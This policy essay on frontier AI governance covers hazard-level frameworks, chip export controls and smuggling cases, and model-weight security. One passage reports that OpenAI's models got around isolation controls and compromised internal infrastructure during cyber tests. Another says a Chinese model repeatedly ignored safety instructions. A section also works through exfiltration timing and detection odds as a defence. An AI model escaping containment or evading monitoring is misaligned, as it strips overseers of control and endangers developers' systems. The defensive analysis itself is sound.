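*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would have the government set the threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and on the protections each level requires. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would then check that the protections matched each model's level.

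The proposal takes its structure from the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. A Category 1 facility could seriously affect people outside the site, a Category 2 facility could affect people across the site, and in Category 3 the harm would stay close to the accident. Operators start by comparing the radioactive material they hold with published threshold amounts. If they hold several materials, they add the fractions:

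sum = (amount of A ÷ threshold for A) + (amount of B ÷ threshold for B) + …

A facility with 60 percent of the threshold amount of one material and 50 percent of the threshold amount of another enters the category because the fractions add up to 1.1, which is over the limit of 1, although neither material would put it there alone. An AI scale would benefit from a similar rule, because several moderate abilities can combine into a dangerous one. But test scores have no common unit. If a model scores 60 percent at finding software flaws and 50 percent at exploiting them, adding the scores doesn't measure how close it is to being able to carry out a cyberattack.

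Nuclear operators work out the possible harm on the assumption that the safety systems do nothing, and only then decide which protections they need. AI regulators could copy this directly by having models tested with their refusals and filters switched off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This is especially important for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove those protections.

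Biosafety levels are probably the better precedent, because they depend on expert judgement more than on quantities. The CDC's four levels run from microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill to dangerous ones, such as Ebola, that need the strictest containment. Each level requires specific equipment, working practices and building features. Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels. The proposal differs mainly in having the government set the levels and requiring every leading developer to meet the same ones.

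Six months seems optimistic. Biologists have studied Ebola since 1976, whereas AI examiners would have to classify models that did not exist a few months earlier. The agencies could probably agree on descriptions of the levels in that time, but developing reliable tests for each level would take longer. Placing examiners inside companies would help, because they could repeat tests as developers add tools and training. The examiners would not have this access to foreign developers or to people who retrain downloaded models.

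## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because the best ones are scarce and countable. A large training run uses tens of thousands of them, usually at one site that draws as much power as a town. But a leak of chips does less lasting damage than a leak of plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material stolen in the 1970s would still work in a bomb. A state that relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling them, because newer chips overtake old ones within a few years.

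### How many chips it takes

The formula for training compute can also show how many chips a developer needs:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site draws about 45 megawatts. A site this large is hard to hide from chip sellers or the electricity company. A developer with only 8,000 chips could still finish the run, but it would take about a year, and by then its competitors would have released better models.

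Running a finished model takes far less. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. One server with eight H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory, can hold about 1,130 gigabytes. An operator with many users would want several servers, but a small group could manage with one or two, and smaller models run on a single good computer. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Renting eight chips at $2 per chip per hour would cost $16 an hour.

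Chip controls can slow a state's training of AI models. They can also limit how widely it uses them, because running millions of copies for intelligence work or automated research takes many chips. They affect small groups only indirectly, because these groups can download a finished model. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they may publish weaker models, which would be less useful to criminals and terrorists. This helps only if developers elsewhere don't publish stronger models instead.

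### From the 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export controls. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The aim was to keep China from buying advanced chips or making its own.

The 2022 rule identified a restricted chip partly by its computing speed and partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and fell outside the rule. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP):

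TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000. The 2023 rule generally required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with lower limits for small chips with high computing power for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored below the limits. Companies can design chips to fall below a published technical limit, as Nvidia has done twice, whereas nobody can redesign plutonium to fall outside the IAEA's rules.

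In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The United States and 18 close partners kept fairly free access, and countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. Most other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s or their equivalent through 2027, though small orders didn't count towards it. The rule was meant to manage where the world's AI computing would be located, and it annoyed many governments that had considered themselves friends of the United States.

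It also introduced the first US export control specifically on model weights. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best published ones. These exemptions made some sense, because a licence cannot keep anyone from a file that is already free to download. But they left developers free to publish new weights, which does most to spread a capability. A developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download. Each strong open-weight release would also have exempted more closed models.

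BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule, according to an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement took 18 months, and it deleted the control on model weights without putting anything in its place.

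### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025, after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS, which had presumed it would refuse such sales, began judging them case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow compliance procedures. The US government also collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

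Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By then Beijing had become the main obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more buyers had licences by July, but deliveries were still negligible. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

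Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Reuters figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which at $20,000 each would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales. If the Reuters figure is right, those chips could carry out 18 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, so what happens to legal sales matters at least as much as smuggling does.

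### Renting chips in third countries

Renting apparently also gave companies headquartered in China access to the best chips, which they could not lawfully buy anywhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there rented computing power to customers in China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that the export rules do not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user.

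BIS released a rule against this practice on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The limit is 12 million TPP, which corresponds to

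12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

In 90 days, 750 chips at 40 percent of full speed can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years, so the limit is low enough to prevent a company from training a leading model at one site. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, which a single training run would require, so it also covers a company that splits a run across 46 sites with 700 chips each. Copies of a finished model do not need to communicate, so a Chinese company may still be able to serve many users from separate sites that each stay below the limit. The eight chips that a terrorist cell might rent are about 1 percent of the limit.

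The obligations continue after the sale: if a data centre later starts providing more than the limit to such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it was not party to the original purchase. Data centres already over the limit had 90 days to get one. The rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. This presumption is probably the most useful part of the rule, because it discourages the companies best placed to ask questions from staying ignorant.

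The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, looks like the weakest part. BIS reasonably says these systems do not pose the same threat, but the chips that run them can also train language models. A data centre would have to check what its customers were doing with the chips, and many customers would object.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. Another provision makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries, including some friendly ones, to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers in Israel that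 lack prior approval.

It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. BIS claims that its 2023 controls on chips "for an entity" in China already covered rented computing, which would make many past contracts illegal. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and the bureau's earlier advice is hard to reconcile with them. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests that it once doubted it had that authority. The bill had not become law when the rule appeared. BIS seems to have a stronger legal basis for attaching conditions to future chip sales, since it clearly has the power to license them.

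There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually say publicly that others wrote its rule, and BIS now has to enforce it.

### Keeping account of chips

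Inspectors could adapt the IAEA's sum for plutonium to a data centre:

chips unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrapped chips) − chips found at the closing count

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 32,000 chips, buys 4,000, sells 1,000 and scraps 1,600 that have failed. It should have 33,400. If inspectors find 33,150, then 250 are missing. A discrepancy of less than 1 percent in a plutonium inventory might be measurement error, but chips can be counted exactly and identified individually, so the owner should be able to explain each of the 250. The missing chips would fill about 31 servers, enough to run many copies of a large open-weight model but not nearly enough to train one.

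| | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Kilograms in storage and in use | Individual chips, whether installed or spare |
| Receipts | Deliveries, and new material from reactors | Purchases from manufacturers, server builders and resellers |
| Shipments | Transfers to another site | Resales, returns and moves between data centres |
| Losses | Waste and radioactive decay | Failed and scrapped chips |
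| Normal discrepancy | Small, because measurements are inexact | None |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kilograms for a first bomb | About 8 chips to run a large model, or 32,000 to train one with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
| What the sum cannot show | Material that nobody declared | Undeclared chips, and who used the declared ones |

The biggest difference is in the last row. A data centre in Malaysia can account for every chip while a company in China uses all of them remotely. To catch this, inspectors would also need an account of chip-hours. A site with 32,000 chips has about 69 million chip-hours to sell in 90 days, and its operator would have to show how many each customer used and how many went unused. Cloud companies already keep similar records for billing, but these show who paid, who may not be the real user.

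#### Registers

A chip register would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to disposal. The closest current measure is probably in Malaysia, whose trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Requiring both is sensible because regulators could compare them and question a site that claims to run 32,000 chips but draws only 5 megawatts. A register would be weakest when chips change owners, since a front company can enter a false buyer as easily as it can put one on an invoice.

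#### End-use checks

In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be. These checks can fail. In a recent case, prosecutors say two brokers filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working servers and moved labels and serial numbers onto them to get through a Commerce Department inspection. The real servers had already gone to China. One of the brokers, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

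A nuclear inspector measures what is inside a container rather than trusting a label that says it holds plutonium. A chip inspector needs an equivalent test, because counting boxes does not show whether the chips are inside. The inspector could, for example, switch on a random sample of servers and have each chip prove its identity with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.

#### Location verification

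A chip could also prove roughly where it is without a visit. A trusted computer at a known location sends it a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (response time ÷ 2) × speed of light

If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since ordinary network delays can also cause one. Smugglers could also keep chips offline, though an inspector could visit if a chip stayed silent for long.

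This would have helped in the warehouse case, because the dummy servers could not have responded and the real ones would have responded too slowly. It does not address rented computing, since those chips really are in Malaysia. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Foreign customers may distrust hardware that reports to an American company. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 contained a hidden tracking or shutdown feature, which Nvidia denied.

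The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification a condition for exporting advanced chips. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then, including the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will decide which of these proposals return. A complete chip register would need either a new law or a much more ambitious use of BIS's reporting powers.

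### Smuggling and prosecutions

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted four federal cases since November 2025, with 11 people charged. The cases follow a similar pattern, in which a company buys chips or servers, names a false customer and sends the goods to China through another country. Dennis puts the total at about $974 million, but the figures for each case measure different things.

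| Case | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro | At least $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024 |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million | Chips exported, or that the company tried to export |
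| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.89 million | Payments received from China |

The $510 million figure covers only a few weeks, so it is probably far too low as an estimate of the whole scheme. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has shown that all of these servers went to China, though some news reports imply it. The manufacturer is not a defendant. Its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and a third man is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

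The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, on 1 October. The FBI alleges that he sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology to the Chinese government. At about $280,000 per eight-chip server, $300 million buys about 8,500 chips, or a quarter of what the 90-day training run would need. This is a rough estimate, since some of the servers contained older and cheaper chips.

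Court cases include only the people who were caught, so they cannot show the total amount of smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to show how well the controls work. Ten thousand chips would be too few to complete one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, while 140,000 would be enough for four such runs at once.

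Other governments have started to prosecute too. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Cases like this matter because most of the chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States.

The legal trade in third countries was probably much larger than smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is at least 45 times the total in the four prosecutions. Not all of the chips behind that revenue would have served Chinese customers, but the forecast suggests that closing a gap in the rules can matter more than catching another front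 company.

### Do the controls buy time?

The main objection to chip controls is that they encourage China to build its own industry. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to buy slower domestic ones. Once it loses access, it has to buy from Nvidia's Chinese rivals, and its orders fund their next designs. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made a version of this argument for years. He had a commercial interest in it, but that doesn't make it wrong. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem when states they had refused to supply built their own enrichment plants.

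Supporters of the controls reply that China would pursue independence anyway, and that the controls slow it down because it cannot yet buy or copy the machines that make the best chips. They argue that this delay gives American developers time to train better models, and defenders time to use those models to repair software. The argument also depends on the cooperation of other countries that supply chipmaking equipment, which Washington has tried to bring together in the Pax Silica coalition.

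Beijing's treatment of the H200 is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The United States offered to sell the chip, but China limited imports to protect its own industry, so relaxing the controls did not persuade China to stop seeking substitutes. The earlier controls may still have prompted that search by convincing Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. A licence that Washington can withdraw at any time would hardly change its mind.

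Recent evidence also suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good enough for the most demanding work. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models. The study found numerical patterns that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never approved for sale to China. If the study is right, the controls have not kept Chinese developers from using Blackwell chips, but those developers also still prefer them to Chinese chips, even though they are banned. The patterns don't show where the chips were, so a developer could have smuggled them into China or rented them in another country when the rules still seemed to allow it.

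Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He might exaggerate the damage to get Washington to soften the rule, but he also has investors to reassure, so the admission carries some weight. The size of the setback is much harder to estimate. Chinese developers have released strong models throughout the period of controls, and nobody can observe how good those models would have been with unlimited chips.

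The cost to the United States depends partly on how many other customers are waiting. Kress said that the November rule will not reduce Nvidia's total revenue because the company has a large backlog of orders. While the backlog lasts, Nvidia can sell the chips withheld from China to other customers and loses little. If demand falls, the lost Chinese sales will reduce its revenue, and the company will have a stronger case for relaxing the controls.

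China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Gallium and germanium go into specialised chips, so each side can restrict something the other's electronics industry needs. This gives Washington a reason to prefer controls that delay China substantially over ones that merely irritate it.

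Trump has suggested letting China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A fixed delay like this could keep China behind while leaving its companies some reason to buy American chips. But buyers can make up for older chips by buying more of them. If a new chip is four times as fast as an old one, a buyer with four times as many old chips has the same total speed, though it pays more for power and has to connect more machines. A policy of selling older chips would therefore need to limit their total computing power as well as their generation.

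## Preventing the theft and open release of model weights

Chip controls do little against an actor that gets hold of a finished model. Keeping the weights from spreading is mostly up to the developer, which has to protect them from theft and decide whether to release them openly.

### How a file differs from uranium or nerve agent

In 2006 Georgian police arrested a smuggler carrying about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium. Once they seized it, nobody else could use it. Police who arrest someone with stolen model weights can seize the computer, but they cannot tell how many copies the thief sent elsewhere first. The developer may not know about the theft, because the original is still in place.

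Stolen model weights are also more immediately useful than a stolen weapon design. Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and an extraction plant, and it did not test its first bomb until 1949. Model weights are the finished product of training, so a thief does not have to repeat the training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the file.

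Stolen model weights can be stored indefinitely, whereas poorly made sarin can break down within weeks. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it keeps its abilities. If it can break into a water company's computers today, it can still do so next year unless the company has fixed the security flaws it exploits.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A year later, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks came through someone the developer had given the weights to, so no one had to break into the developer's systems.

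### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. It defined five levels of protection for weights, based on the attacker each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
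| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the best such agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A state with $1 billion to spend on stealing a model could use the money to train one instead. It is therefore most likely to attempt a level 5 operation when it lacks chips or know-how, or when the model it wants is far ahead of its own. Chip controls probably make theft more attractive, so a government that tightens them should expect more attempts to steal weights.

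In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the classification to two unnamed people and says Reuters could not verify it. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes a named source, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

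Anthropic's own account supports this. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the report, the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. The admission about its own security is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weakness, but its claim about competitors is harder to check. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, was slightly more generous and guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3 and that a few had started on level 4.

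If these assessments are right, the leading developers can probably keep their weights from most criminals and terrorist groups, but they cannot count on keeping them from China or any other state that has first-rate hackers and makes the theft a priority.

Insiders are a problem at every level because they already have access. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, had hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. That January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the OpenAI case when he called commercial and state espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*,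 but he did not say that a state was behind it. Neither case is known to have involved weights, but they show that people inside AI companies may try to take secrets, which is a reason to limit how many of them can access the weights.

Insider threats may include AI systems as well as people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during cyber tests in 2026 the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. A developer therefore has to protect its weights from AI agents already working inside its network, some of which may be better than most criminals at finding security flaws.

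### Slowing the copy down

The size of the file is one of the few physical facts that favour the defender. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time it takes to send the file out of a building depends on the speed of the outgoing connection:

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
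| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief can start after the security staff go home and finish before midnight. At 1 megabit, the thief has to go unnoticed for three months. Suppose that the developer's monitoring has a 5 percent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day:

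chance of escaping notice = 0.95^(number of days)

The thief has a better than 99 percent chance of escaping notice during a 2.2-hour transfer, but less than a 1 percent chance during a 93-day one. The thief's real odds in the slow transfer are probably better, because a gap in the monitoring found on the first day may still be there on the fiftieth. Compressing the file would also shorten the transfer, though it usually lowers the model's quality. Even so, limiting the transfer speed gives the developer time to react, which monitoring cannot do if the file is gone in an hour.

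A developer can set a low limit on outgoing data because text takes up so little space. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, sends out only 0.32 megabits per second. It could serve all its customers through a connection of 1 megabit per second, though images and video would need much more. But a site with 1,000 such servers needs 320 megabits per second for its answers alone, enough to send out a terabyte in about seven hours. The developer therefore has to limit each server separately and also watch for many servers sending out unusual data at once.

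According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic lists ten controls, including limiting outgoing bandwidth, requiring two people to approve access to the weights, and allowing only approved programs to run. The company withheld caveats about six of the ten from the public version of its report without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the bandwidth limits are.

These limits work only where the developer controls how data leaves its systems. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it uses more data centres from more providers, some with weaker security than others. A slow connection also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and using confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them.

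### Can a company keep out a superpower?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that AI companies could stop the most capable states from stealing their weights. They seem to be right for 2026. A model that customers use online has to be connected to the internet, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect such a model from the best attackers. It also judged that developing the necessary measures might take around five years.

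The claim also suits the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* to deter rival states by threatening sabotage. The paper lists transparency into data centres among the measures that would keep this deterrence stable. A laboratory that no foreign agency could penetrate would be harder to watch and to sabotage. Someone who doubts that deterrence by sabotage will work has more reason to want strong security.

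Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 2026) that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as its own responsibility rather than leave it to business decisions. Their case is strongest for things a company cannot buy. Rosen mentions classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which a government can share. No company can match the intelligence services in learning which foreign agency is planning an operation and against whom.

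But stronger protection, according to Rosen, would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Government help does not remove that risk, and a company that takes these measures alone loses ground to competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would at least impose the delay on every American laboratory equally, though not on foreign ones.

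Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry that strict security would drive away foreign researchers, but this objection is weaker for weights than for research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways an adversary could learn the techniques behind a model, including casual conversations and conference talks. Protecting ideas from the best state agencies could require government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Weights are easier to confine because most staff can work with a model without reading or copying the whole weights file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas. It would then have to vet a few dozen people very thoroughly instead of thousands.

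This compromise leaves the ideas exposed, and a rival power could use them to train its own model more cheaply. A terrorist group could do almost nothing with the ideas because it has no large stock of chips, so protecting the weights matters far more for keeping capabilities from small groups.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of requirements for the top level, meaning data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies. Building these data centres will take much longer than writing the requirements, so a realistic aim for the next few years would be to reach level 4. A state would then have to use one of its best teams and its most valuable undisclosed flaws to steal the weights, so even an agency capable of the theft would succeed less often.

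### The case for publishing weights

Protecting weights from theft does not restrict access to a model once its developer has published them. Many developers publish weights for good reasons. Researchers who have the weights can study how a model works internally and repeat an experiment years later, even if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Open-weight models also put downward pressure on the prices of hosted ones.

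Governments also value independence. A country that relies on an American provider can lose access if the US government or the company changes its mind, and the June 2026 US limits on access to the newest models made that risk easier to imagine. The argument also applies domestically. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of advanced AI and accepts that the security risks are real, but he warns that careless restrictions could leave the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

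Defenders also benefit from open weights. A utility can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in software on a network with no internet connection, and a small security firm can adapt one to its own tools. If only a few hundred selected organisations can use the best cyber models, everyone else has to wait for them to find and repair the flaws.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI argued in a submission to the US government that restricting open models would weaken American competitiveness "without meaningfully curbing the advancements of foreign adversaries". This is persuasive about China, which trains its own models, but less so about a terrorist cell, which depends entirely on what others publish or host. An American restriction would affect the cell only if the restricted model would have been better than the best Chinese model the cell could download anyway.

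### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the lag between open and closed models by comparing dates:

lag = date when an open-weight model first reaches a score − date when a closed model first reached it

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, finds a lag of four to seven months on its cyber tasks. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models, most of which are open-weight, score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different models and tests, but all are well under a year.

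Anthropic first released Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, a downloadable model with similar cyber abilities would appear between August and November. Nobody has shown that one arrived in that period. However, Mint reported that the security firm Irregular found that a model from Z.ai, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, could carry out complex cyberattacks in controlled simulations. The model also repeatedly ignored safety instructions in separate tests.

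The lag between closed and open models can be longer than the figures suggest. A developer may use a closed model internally for months before releasing it, and an open model may match a closed one on a test that its developers trained it for but do worse on real work. Distillation can shorten the lag, and so can theft, if the thief publishes the weights.

The lag between closed and open models also limits how much good security can achieve. A criminal group that would need a year to steal a model can instead wait six months and download one nearly as good. Theft makes more sense for a state that wants the best model immediately, which is another reason to judge a developer's security mainly by how well it would withstand an attack by a state. If the leading open developers stopped releasing weights, the best closed models would stay out of reach for longer, and more actors would have a reason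 to steal them.

### The case against

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that when high-performing models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce refusals or check what the model is used for. If a provider makes a mistake with a hosted model, it can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall a model after openly releasing the weights.

A pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps online platforms deal with terrorist material, suggests how much depends on those filters and refusals. The testers prompted AI models, with their ordinary safeguards in place, to help malicious actors prepare terrorist activity. They judged that almost a third of the responses would give meaningful uplift, according to results published by the Combating Terrorism Center.

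The pilot judged the models' text but could not measure how much they helped people because, like the Government Accountability Office's tests, it had no comparison group working without AI. An average across models can also hide large differences between careful and careless developers. The result is still worrying because the models had been trained to refuse such requests.

The refusal rate matters less for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. The article says this is probably possible for all such models. It distinguishes a model's capability, which sets the most help it could give, from its safeguards, which determine how much of that help it will give. A regulator deciding whether someone may publish a model should therefore look mainly at its capability.

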